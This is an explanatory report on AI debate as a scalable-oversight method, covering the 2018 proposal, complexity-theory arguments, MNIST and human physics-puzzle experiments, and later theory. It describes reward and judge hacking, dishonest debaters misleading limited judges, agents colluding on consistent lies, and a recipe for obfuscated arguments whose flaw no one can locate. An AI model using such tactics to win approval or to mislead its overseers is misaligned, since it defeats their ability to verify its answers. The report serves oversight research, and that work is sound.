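# AI debate as a way to get truthful judgements, in oversight, forecasting and decision support

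## The problem of judging answers one cannot check

AI debate is a method for judging answers that the judge could not reliably check alone. Two AI agents, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which has won. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and usually knows less than the debaters or reasons less well. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to evaluate directly. Researchers have since tried similar arrangements when the goal is just a good answer, such as a forecast or a verdict on a disputed factual claim.

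### Training on approval

Developers first train a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, to predict text. They then shape its behaviour with feedback on its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers to the same request. Developers use many such comparisons to build a reward model, which predicts how well a person would rate any new answer, and they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with an AI judge.

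A computer can test some answers, such as a sum or a program that must pass fixed tests, but much of what people want from AI systems cannot be tested this way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples summaries of long documents, open-ended research, and questions that depend on a trade-off between values. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), developers in such domains rely mainly on preferences between answers and on scores against a written list of criteria.

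The model is rewarded for what the evaluator thinks of its answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the evaluator cannot tell true answers from false ones, training will teach the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, sets out the arithmetic for a judge who sees an answer but has no reference solution to compare it with. Let *a* be the share of the model's answers that are correct, *m* the share of correct answers that the judge mistakenly rejects, and *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The judge then approves a fraction

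*p* = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

of all the answers. Take a model that is right half the time, and a judge who never rejects a right answer but accepts one wrong answer in five. Approval stands at 60%. If the model improves until it is right three times in four, approval rises to 80%. It also rises to 80% if the model is still right only half the time but has learned to write wrong answers of which the judge accepts three in five. The reward is the same in both cases. The excess of approval over truth, *p* − *a*, can be as large as 1 − *a*, so there is most room for this failure on tasks that the model often gets wrong.

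A model is reward hacking when it raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring, and judge hacking when the errors are the judge's. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, faulty reasoning and moral blind spots among the reasons human raters err. More careful judges would help, but only up to a point. The harder case is a rater who pays full attention and still cannot tell whether an answer is right, such as someone who reads a piece of code and cannot work out what it will do when it runs. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, calls this expertise-limited verification and counts it among five bottlenecks in human supervision. It is unlikely to ease by itself. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that each new generation of models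 produces longer and more complex outputs for people to evaluate.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. Most of these methods use AI to help the supervisor. For example, one model may point out faults in another's work, or the supervisor may split a hard question into easier ones for models to answer. UK AISI describes the common idea as reducing a hard problem to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. In debate, an opponent trying to win has to find the easier problem.

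### Two advisers and a lease

Suppose a tenant wants to know whether her landlord may raise the rent this year, but she has not read her forty-page lease. One adviser says no, because the lease fixes the rent for its full term. A second says yes, and points to clause 14, which permits a yearly increase. The first replies that clause 14 applies only to leases longer than two years. The dispute now depends on the length of the lease, which the tenant can check on the first page in a few seconds.

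An adviser who worked alone and wanted a yes could have quoted clause 14 accurately and stopped there. To avoid the mistake, the tenant would have had to find the restriction herself, without knowing it existed.

This example is an easy case for debate. The first adviser knew about the restriction, and the argument ended in a fact that the tenant could look up. If it had ended in a clause that two good lawyers read differently, she would have had to choose between two confident speakers. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current scalable oversight methods assume that one person can judge each part of a problem clearly and correctly, but experts are likely to keep disagreeing about some parts of a difficult research question. Breaking up the question is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they may not be.

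The tenant can also be at a disadvantage in two ways. If her advisers have read the lease and she has not, there is an information gap, meaning that the debaters can see evidence the judge cannot. Once she has the lease, all three can see the same text, but there is still an ability gap if the argument depends on how courts interpret such clauses, because the advisers are better at law.

The distinction affects what one can conclude when a judge does well. An adviser can close an information gap by reading out the right page, and the judge's answers will improve even if she has become no better at weighing arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore separate retrieving evidence from verifying an answer. Information gaps are popular partly because experimenters can create them easily, by hiding a text from the judge. But Kenton,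 Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, expect future systems to surpass people in mathematical reasoning and creativity as well as in knowledge. If they are right, the ability gap is more important to test, although real cases will often involve both.

### Compared with what

The usual measure of success is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge chooses the correct answer. Experimenters can compute it only on questions whose answers they already know, so they have to withhold information from the judge or choose a judge who doesn't know the answers. An accuracy of 75%, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing how the same judge would have done under some other arrangement.

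The simplest alternative to debate is direct judging, in which the judge sees the question and the candidate answers and decides without hearing any argument. Another is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a baseline for debate. A single agent, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The experimenters assign the answer at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. They intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which an expert is as likely to argue for a false answer as a true one, and the person judging cannot easily tell which it is.

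Whether debate appears to help a judge can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a judge choosing between two answers is right 70% of the time without hearing any arguments. A consultant then argues for one answer and persuades her in 80% of sessions, whether or not that answer is correct. She is right in 80% of sessions with an honest consultant and 20% with a dishonest one, or 50% overall if the two are equally common. If she instead hears two debaters whose arguments cancel out, she falls back on her own opinion and is right 70% of the time. Debate beats consultancy by 20 percentage points in this example, but it does not improve on her unaided judgement.

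Comparing debate with consultancy is still useful because it helps show whether an opponent protects the judge from a persuasive expert who may be lying, which is a real worry with models trained on approval. But Kenton and colleagues accept in their 2024 paper that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because a coin flip decides whether the consultant argues for the right or the wrong answer. They would consider it strong evidence for debate if judges did clearly better with debate than with direct judging and, where there is a hidden text, did as well as judges who had read all of it.

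In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues prefer it because the consultant is no longer weakened by having to argue for something it would not endorse. It is also closer to ordinary chatbot use. But if the consultant is right 85% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 85% without catching any errors. Overall accuracy therefore does not show how the judge does on questions where the consultant is wrong, which is what a supervisor most needs to know.

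Another approach uses each judge as their own control. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ask judges for an answer and a confidence level before the debate and again after it. The first answer serves as the direct-judging baseline, and comparing it with the second shows how many judges moved from wrong to right and how many moved from right to wrong. An average would hide the judges who moved from right to wrong if enough others moved the other way.

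A judge's stated confidence matters as well as her accuracy. If she knows she is unsure, she can wait or ask for help before acting on a wrong answer, which a judge who is certain will probably not do. Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often she is right. If she is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers she gives with 70% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other level. To measure calibration, researchers commonly sort judgements into bands of confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more judgements. A calibrated judge can still be inaccurate, since someone who tosses a coin on every two-way question and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

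### Three formats that share a name

In the format closest to a courtroom, two debaters receive opposing answers and each must defend its own. They may write their arguments at the same time or take turns. Normally one answer is right, so one debater is instructed to argue for a false one. This keeps the experiment balanced but makes it somewhat less realistic. In a variant that Kenton and colleagues call open debate, one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other takes the opposite side.

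In the proposer-and-critic format, one agent, the proposer, produces an answer, and another, the critic, looks for faults in it. The judge decides whether the proposer's answer is correct instead of choosing between two ready-made answers. This suits tasks such as writing a program, where there is no natural second answer to argue for. Researchers differ on how hostile the critic should be. In the 2026 training work of Kenton and colleagues, the critic gains exactly what the proposer loses, even if the proposer was right. Elasky and colleagues instead let the critic agree with the proposer, and both can win.

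In cooperative debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, often choosing the final answer by majority vote. The models do not have to oppose one another, and there is usually no weaker judge. The aim is a better answer from the group. Success is not evidence that a weak supervisor can oversee a strong model, because no weak supervisor took part. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes one hybrid, in which the models work through their disagreements step by step and a judge then examines the consensus. A judge may find a consensus easier to follow than opposing arguments, but if the models share a mistake, there will be no disagreement to draw attention to it.

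### Helping a decision, or training a model

Some people ask an AI for advice because they must decide something now, such as whether to believe a claim or make an investment. Debate helps them if it leads to a better decision than they would have made without it, without taking too long. They would usually talk to one model instead, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that such a conversation has the structure of consultancy.

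One example is a conference organiser who reviews a model's claim that a schedule contains no conflicts. The organiser can check randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, a single random check has a 1% chance of finding the problem, and twenty checks would miss it about four times in five. An opposing agent that had found the conflict could name the room and the hour, so the organiser would need only one check.

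The other use of debate, and the original one, is as a source of reward. The judge's verdict becomes the training signal, so the debaters learn to do more of what wins. Irving and colleagues remark that after training, the model can simply state its answer without a debate. The hope is that it has learned to avoid answers that an opponent could refute. The goal is for the trained model's answers to be true, and the judge's accuracy matters as a means to that. Elasky and colleagues point out that a judge who accepts a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while one who rejects a right answer only withholds a reward.

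Many experiments on debate involve no such training. Researchers instead prompt existing models to debate and measure how well the judge does. This is a sensible first step and costs much less, but it provides only indirect evidence. Kenton and colleagues stress in the 2024 paper that the theoretical guarantees hold only for debaters that have been fully trained against the judge. A model trained to be honest may argue badly for a falsehood when told to, which would make the judge's task look easier than it would otherwise be. Training to win could make both debaters better at exposing flaws but also better at exploiting the judge, and a test with debaters that haven't been trained to win cannot show which effect would be larger.

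## The 2018 proposal for debate between two AI agents

Irving and colleagues proposed choosing the rules of a debate so that telling the truth is the best way to win, then training AI systems to play as well as possible. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving traced the idea to amplification, Christiano's method of answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, and to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten leading human players at Go. He had been imagining a model that explains another model's answers, then a further model that explains the explanations, and so on with no obvious end. He drew on AlphaGo to solve this problem. If each new model has to find flaws in what the last one produced, the series becomes a game between two opponents, and computers had just become extremely good at learning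 such games.

### The rules

Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge's only instruction may be to choose the agent that said the most useful true thing. The agents are rewarded only for winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one agent gains exactly what the other loses.

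The agents choose their own answers and may give the same one, so neither has to lie or try to fool the judge. Irving and colleagues counted this as an advantage of the proposal.

The model trains by self-play, arguing both sides of each debate. At first it only has to beat a weak version of itself, but as its arguments improve, so do the objections it must answer. Training requires more debates than people could judge, so a reward model trained on a sample of human verdicts judges in their place. The trained debater can answer a question without a debate. For more important questions, Irving suggested in the interview that one could run a thousand simulated debates to see which answer tends to win, or judge a few of them oneself.

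The judge does not have to read everything the agents produce. In Irving's example, each agent is asked to write a book, and the two then debate which book is better. If one 300-page book contains a subtly wrong argument, the other agent only has to point to the passage.

### Alaska or Bali

The 2018 paper illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska. The judge has no objection to Alaska but cannot tell whether somewhere else would be better. The other agent, Bob, answers Bali, which is warmer, and the judge now prefers it. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can check this claim, and Bob wins unless Alice has a further reply.

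The judge's opinion changes with every statement, so the outcome depends on when the debate stops. After Bob's first statement, the judge might have felt sure about Bali because they had forgotten about passports. After Alice's reply, they might have felt equally sure about Alaska because they didn't know about the faster passport service. Irving and colleagues therefore end the debate when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

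The debate leaves out most of what could be said about the two places, such as the beaches or how cold Alaska is in February. All the possible arguments form a tree, in which every claim branches into possible replies, and every reply into further replies. A debate follows a single path through this tree. The path is informative because strong debaters choose their best reply at each step. If Bob had known a better objection to Alaska, he would have used it. Similarly, a novice who watches one game between two Go masters can learn something about which is stronger by counting the score, without understanding the moves.

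For one path to represent the whole tree, the agents have to stick to their answers. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, even if Hawaii was the best choice, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska. An agent also loses if its opponent refutes one of its arguments, however good the others were. Human judges may find this hard to accept, because someone who has heard one moving argument and one that was refuted will be tempted to keep believing the first. The paper suggests that judges may need explicit instructions not to do this.

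The proposal's central claim is that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A lie has to fit with everything else the judge can find out. The liar may need more lies to support it, and the opponent needs to expose only one of them. If the claim holds, honesty is the best strategy for both agents, and Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would lead to it. They thought the claim should be tested separately in each setting.

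The proposal's claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie could easily be wrong. A lie may take one sentence to state and an hour to refute. Researchers later described obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that reach a false conclusion through a faulty step neither debater can locate. Tests with language models have given the claim some support. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models persuaded the judge more often when they defended positions they already held. But the questions were subjective, so the experiment is better evidence that sincerity helps a debater than that truth does.

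### What a limited judge can settle

The paper's theoretical argument replaces the human judge with a computer program with limited time, to work out how hard a question such a judge could settle with the debaters' help. It comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them.

A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists treat this as a rough standard for what is feasible. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time judge could answer them without help from any agent.

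NP contains the problems for which a polynomial-time program can check a proof that the answer is yes. Suppose the question is whether 8,633 has a divisor between 2 and 90. Finding one by hand is tedious, but if Alice offers 89, the judge can check it with one division, which gives exactly 97. If there were no such divisor, no number Alice offered would pass. For a number hundreds of digits long, the search may be infeasible, but the division is still quick. One statement from one agent therefore extends the problems a polynomial-time judge can decide from P to NP. In symbols, the judge evaluates ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), where *q* is the question, *x* is Alice's statement, *H* is the judge's program, and ∃ means "there exists".

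Other questions, such as whether the first player can force a win in a long board game, have no known short proof. Showing the judge a good first move proves little, because the opponent may have a strong reply, to which there may be an even stronger answer. The second agent's job is to look for those replies for the judge.

A small formula shows how the two agents' moves fit together. Let *x*, *y* and *z* each be 0 or 1, and consider

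∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z*: (*x* = 1 or *y* = 1) and (*y* ≠ *z*).

The symbol ∀ means "for all", so the formula states that there is a value of *x* such that, for every value of *y*, some value of *z* makes both brackets true. Alice wants to show that this is so and chooses the values marked ∃. Bob wants to show that it isn't and chooses the value marked ∀. They move in the order written:

1. Alice sets *x* to 1, which makes the first bracket true whatever happens next.
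2. Bob sets *y* to 0 or 1.
3. Alice sets *z* to the other value, which makes the second bracket true, and wins.

If Alice had begun with *x* = 0, Bob would have set *y* to 0 and made the first bracket false. But Alice can win however Bob plays, which is equivalent to the formula being true. The order of moves matters. If the formula began ∃*x* ∃*z* ∀*y*, Alice would have to fix *z* before seeing *y*. Bob would then set *y* to the same value, making the second bracket false whatever Alice had chosen, so that version of the formula is false.

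The judge receives three digits, such as 1, 0 and 1, and checks the two brackets without needing to work out this strategy. Three variables have eight combinations, so the judge could have tried them all. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations, but a debate still ends with 100 digits and one evaluation of the formula.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Evaluating formulas of this kind is in PSPACE, because a program can try the combinations one after another, reusing the same memory. Conversely, by a standard theorem, any problem in PSPACE can be written as an alternating formula of polynomial length. Irving and colleagues conclude that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play produces the right answer in polynomially many statements. Computer scientists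 believe that PSPACE extends far beyond NP.

One of the paper's examples, counting prime numbers, shows how debate reduces a large false claim to a small one. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes between 1 and 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice must divide her claim between the two halves of the range, and she says there are four primes up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again disputes the second count. Alice then claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob disputes the last claim, and Alice must name the prime. She says 15, and the judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5.

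If a total is wrong, the figure for at least one of its halves is also wrong, so Alice cannot remove the error by splitting the range. Sixteen numbers take four splits, and 2¹⁰⁰ numbers take only 100. The judge adds up pairs of figures and checks a single number at the end. If Alice had started with the correct total, Bob could not have won.

### From the theorem to people and trained models

The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake, and it allows a different judge for each problem. Real supervisors bring their own abilities and biases to every problem. A judge who makes an error in one of the additions, or who believes Alice's claim about 15, gives the wrong verdict even if both agents debate perfectly.

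The theorem also assumes idealised debaters, which have unlimited computing power and always find the best move. Complexity theorists had studied such contests decades earlier, but *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls the assumption too strong for AI systems. A model that has learned from a finite number of debates will miss some of the best replies, and the theorem does not show how often a lie would win as a result, or that training would bring a model close to optimal play. Irving and colleagues present the argument only as an analogy, and they do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude from it that a weak supervisor need not, in principle, limit what a well-supervised system can do.

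Later theory has made the idealised picture even more favourable. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their scheme, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 23 bits (0s or 1s). This would save a lot of expensive human time, but the result again assumes all-powerful debaters, one of whom can always find the faulty step.

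### Arguing with pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a serious debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a neural network, saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", so in this report's terms they tested an information gap.

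The judge was trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few pixels picked at random from the non-black parts of an image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six such pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. The judge then stayed fixed during the debates. In each debate, an honest player argued for the true digit, and a liar had to name a false digit at the start and argue for it. The players took turns revealing one non-black pixel until the judge had seen six, or four in the shorter game. The player whose digit the judge then scored higher won.

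In a harder version, the liar did not have to commit to a digit. The judge considered all ten, and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The experimenters played nine games for every image, one for each possible lie, and counted the image as a win for honesty only if the honest player won all nine. This makes it less likely that much of the gain in the last column came from choosing between two digits instead of ten, which is normally easier.

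Making the liar commit to a digit in advance made a large difference, especially with four pixels. A liar who can wait may reveal pixels that fit several wrong digits and let the judge settle on any of them, while one who has said "8" has to make the image look like an 8. This supports the reasoning behind the holiday example, where an agent that changed its answer lost. The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. "AI safety via debate" attributes this to the rule against revealing black pixels, since an honest player could otherwise have easily disproved an 8 by showing black where an 8 has a stroke.

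The result is encouraging but narrow. The players could mislead by choosing which pixels to reveal, but they could not misreport a pixel, so all the evidence the judge saw was true. The improvement is over random pixels, and "AI Safety via Debate" reports no test in which a single player, honest or not, chose all six. The results therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from having an opponent and how much from having someone pick informative pixels. The debaters chose their moves by searching 10,000 simulated continuations per turn, with full access to the judge network, rather than by learning to debate. The experiment shows that near-optimal play favours honesty in this game, but leaves open whether training would find such play.

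The team also built a website where people could try a version with photographs. Two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, and a judge who cannot see it has to decide which it is. The debaters may say anything they like, but each can reveal only one pixel. Suppose the honest player says that a spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar answers that it is a blade of grass. The honest player points out that grass would continue above and below the spot. The liar has to invent something else, and the argument continues until they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest player usually won. Irving and colleagues add that they usually had to limit how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance, because inventing a detailed lie is hard work. Future AI systems may find it easier than people do.

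### The authors' own doubts

Much of the paper is about ways debate might fail, several of which involve the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob may be unable to persuade the judge otherwise, particularly when his argument depends on premises that both agents accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suspect that debate works well above some threshold of judging ability, but they do not know whether people are above it. They suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or training people to judge.

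A judge may also fail to understand what the agents are arguing about. "AI safety via debate" gives the example of a mathematical proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. Bob defends the lemma by citing a theorem and a definition, and they continue until they disagree about a single inference. In principle, the judge can check its logic without knowing what the terms mean. The paper acknowledges that readers will probably feel uneasy about this, and asks whether people could do it reliably. Some conclusions also don't depend on any single step. If twenty weak pieces of evidence together make a strong case, a debate that narrows to one of them may not show the judge how strong the case is. An agent can summarise the evidence and let its opponent challenge any part of the summary, but this works cleanly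 only when the pieces combine simply, as numbers do in a sum.

Even if perfect play is honest, the slightly imperfect play that training produces might not be. Self-play could also cycle between honesty and lying. Once both agents learn to be honest, they no longer meet lies and lose their skill at exposing them, so one agent could start lying again and win for a while. An agent that expects to lose has reason to gamble on a confusing or misleading argument, just as a losing Go player starts a risky fight. And if learning to debate uses up some of a model's capacity, developers may prefer models that they trained more cheaply and less safely.

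In the 2019 interview, Irving also raised a concern about the model that stands in for the human judge. The proposal assumes that judging is easier than debating. If this model had to reason as well as a person before the debaters could learn from it, developers would need to solve the problem that debate was meant to solve before they could train the judge.

Irving and colleagues also concede that training a very capable system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They preferred to keep the agents opposed rather than try to make training safer by rewarding both when both are honest. The trainers have no independent way to recognise honesty, and two agents that share a reward could agree on a consistent set of lies. They also wanted statements short, so that manipulating the judge would take several turns and the opponent could point it out.

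Some questions will be too hard for any debate to settle. The paper proposes letting agents say so, provided they can defend that claim, since otherwise they could safely answer "nobody knows" to every question. A debate that ends in honest ignorance does little harm, but a successful lie could be disastrous, and the judge may not be able to tell which kinds of question are likely to produce one.

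### When the truthful answer wins

The 2018 paper does not give conditions under which its central claim holds. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) looks for such conditions in a simplified model called feature debate. The world is a list of facts, or features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Each debater may reveal a fixed number of facts and may not misstate them. The judge updates her beliefs correctly on each fact, but as if it had been revealed by chance rather than chosen by a debater. A debater does well if its answer is closer than its opponent's to the judge's final belief. A debate promotes truth, in the strict sense, if optimal play always leads to the correct answer.

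The main positive result is that debate promotes truth if the answer depends on no more facts than one debater has turns, because either debater can then reveal everything relevant without help. With one turn too few, the error can at worst be as large as the scale allows.

Some questions are difficult because one side needs a longer argument than the other. Kovařík and Carey call these unfair questions. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its bolts are sound, and all ten are. The judge starts by giving each bolt an even chance of being sound, independently of the others, so the chance that all ten are sound is 1 in 1,024. Each debater may reveal three facts. The one arguing that the bridge is safe reveals three sound bolts, while the other reveals facts about the paint, which don't affect the judge's estimate. Seven bolts remain unknown, so the judge's final estimate is 1 in 128,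 and the debater who said "almost certainly unsafe" wins. If each debater could reveal ten facts, the honest one would show that every bolt is sound and win.

In the original game, the honest debater could have said "all ten bolts are sound" and challenged the opponent to name a bad one. One inspection would then have decided the debate. Feature debate doesn't allow such general claims, which let the 2018 game cover a large question in a few steps. Kovařík and Carey recognise this limitation, and think that general claims, together with rules that hold debaters to them, are probably critical to debate's success. Their examples are best read as showing what happens when a debater can only list evidence.

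"AI safety via debate" also argues that if reversing the speaking order greatly changes who wins, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The MNIST results fit this. When the liar had to commit to a digit, the honest player's success rate changed by about three percentage points depending on who moved first. Without commitment, it changed by 14 points in the six-pixel game and 17 in the four-pixel game, and the judge was also less accurate in these games. This check doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it is useful for the questions debate is meant for.

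Kovařík and Carey mostly take the judge's way of deciding as given. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, ask what rule a judge should announce in advance. In their running example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two economists, one on each side, know every historical case, but the politician has time to check only four cases from each. Of 40 relevant increases, 32 support one side and 8 the other. Both economists can easily produce four good examples, so the politician cannot tell from the examples which side has the 32.

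The politician can still find out which economist had more cases to choose from. Suppose the politician publishes a random ranking of all the sets of four cases that either economist might submit, and promises the win to whoever submits the higher-ranked set. Each economist then submits their highest-ranked set. An economist with 32 cases has 35,960 possible sets and one with 8 cases has only 70, so the economist with 8 cases wins only about once in 500 debates. If the economists also know which cases their opponent can use, a more elaborate rule picks the better-supported side with at least 99.99% accuracy.

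The result is surprising because the ranking has nothing to do with wages, but this also shows the rule's main limitation. The rule depends on how many valid arguments each side has and ignores how good they are, so a side with one decisive study and few others would lose to a side with many weak ones. The politician must also commit to the rule publicly, and the economists must work out their best response, even though a full table of outcomes for this small example would have about 65 million rows and as many columns. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete in general. It is therefore among the hardest problems in NP, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

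Both models assume that what the debaters tell the judge is true or that the judge can check it. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses the case where debaters can say anything without penalty and the judge cannot verify it. Even an ideal judge then has no guarantee of doing better than if it ignored the debate. Each debater says whatever seems most likely to win, true or not, so in the worst case the messages carry no information about the answer.

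## Arguments whose flaw no one can find, and the protocols designed to handle them

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tried the 2018 proposal with people in place of the AI debaters. One person defended the correct answer to a physics question, another defended a wrong one, and a judge who knew less physics than either chose between them. The dishonest debaters found many ways to avoid defeat, and the team could write rules against most of them. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes one the team could not stop, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. Much of the later theory of debate is a response to this problem.

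### Debates about physics puzzles

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but mislead most people. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same.) The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

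At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, in turns of up to 350 characters, and paid online workers judged the debates. The workers tended to rush, but able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably identify the honest debater either. For later debates, Barnes and Christiano wanted judges who would read carefully but still find the debates hard, so they accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

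The team dropped an early plan to compare debate with direct judging and with a single explanation that might be right or wrong, because it wanted to find and fix failures quickly. The debates are therefore good evidence of how a format can go wrong, but they do not show how much debate helps a judge.

In the free exchanges, dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, claimed not to understand them, or changed the subject by asking new ones. The team responded by dividing the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters make several claims and object to each other's, and the next round deals with just one of the disputed claims. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. This makes it harder to change the subject, but a debater can still make several true claims that together suggest something false, which leaves her opponent with no false claim to challenge. The team therefore let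 the opponent dispute whether the claims supported her answer. A dishonest debater could also prevent the debate from ending by repeatedly steering back to the same question, so the team deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic.

Ambiguous words caused more trouble. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says that three lie between 0 and 5, and two lie between 5 and 10. If her opponent disputes the lower count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the upper one, she lists 5 and 7. Both counts are right if "between" includes the end points, but then she has counted 5 twice. She can wait to see which count he disputes before deciding what she meant by "between".

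To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of her at that moment, and her opponent can later ask the copy what she meant. The copy does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. The opponent knows which meaning to attack if the copy always gives the same answer, and can quote the contradiction to the judge if its answers vary.

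Developers can save a copy of a language model but not of a person, so for human debaters Barnes and Christiano suggest rewinding the debate when an answer surprises the opponent, or calling in a teammate who has read only as far as the disputed statement. In theory, cross-examination also extends the class of problems a limited judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. Like the original result, this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

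### A mistake that neither side can locate

In the earlier example, 8,633 is 89 times 97, but Bob can show that it isn't prime without finding either factor. If *p* is an odd prime, 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. But 2⁸⁶³² leaves a remainder of 7,020 when divided by 8,633, so 8,633 cannot be prime. A computer can do the same calculation quickly for a number hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such a number on an ordinary computer.

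Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two primes. Suppose both debaters have calculated that the number isn't prime, but Alice claims that it is. She says that it has no factor in the lower half of the range where one could lie, and none in the upper half. One of these statements must be false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing roughly where a factor is. He picks a half at random, Alice divides it in two, and they continue until they reach a single candidate. The range contains about 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates, so Bob has almost no chance of arriving at the one that divides the number. The judge tries the division, finds that the candidate isn't a factor, as Alice said, and declares her the winner.

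This is an obfuscated argument. In the 2018 theorem, Bob had unlimited computing power, so he would have pointed straight to the factor. Alice does not need to be cleverer than Bob to win here, and she doesn't know where her mistake is either.

The judge could instead believe Bob when he says there is a mistake somewhere in Alice's argument, but a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a sound argument. For example, Bob's proof that RSA-2048 isn't prime depends on a theorem, which depends on several smaller results, and Alice can say that one of them must be wrong but that she can't tell which. Checking a few steps probably won't show the judge who is right, because every step of Bob's proof is correct and so is almost every step of Alice's. If an argument has a thousand steps and one mistake, twenty random checks will find it only 2% of the time. The judge will therefore reject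 many true arguments if he rejects long ones whenever someone doubts them, and will accept false ones if he accepts any argument in which nobody can find the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a good debater. Bob could explain that checking his proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so the failure to find a mistake in it means more. They worry more about arguments that resemble ordinary expert reasoning, and they describe how to build them. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, *F*. She picks a statement, *A*, that she thinks is as likely to be true as false, and argues that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. If *A* is true, the implication is false, and if *A* is false, the implication holds. Exactly one of her two claims is therefore wrong, but she doesn't know which.

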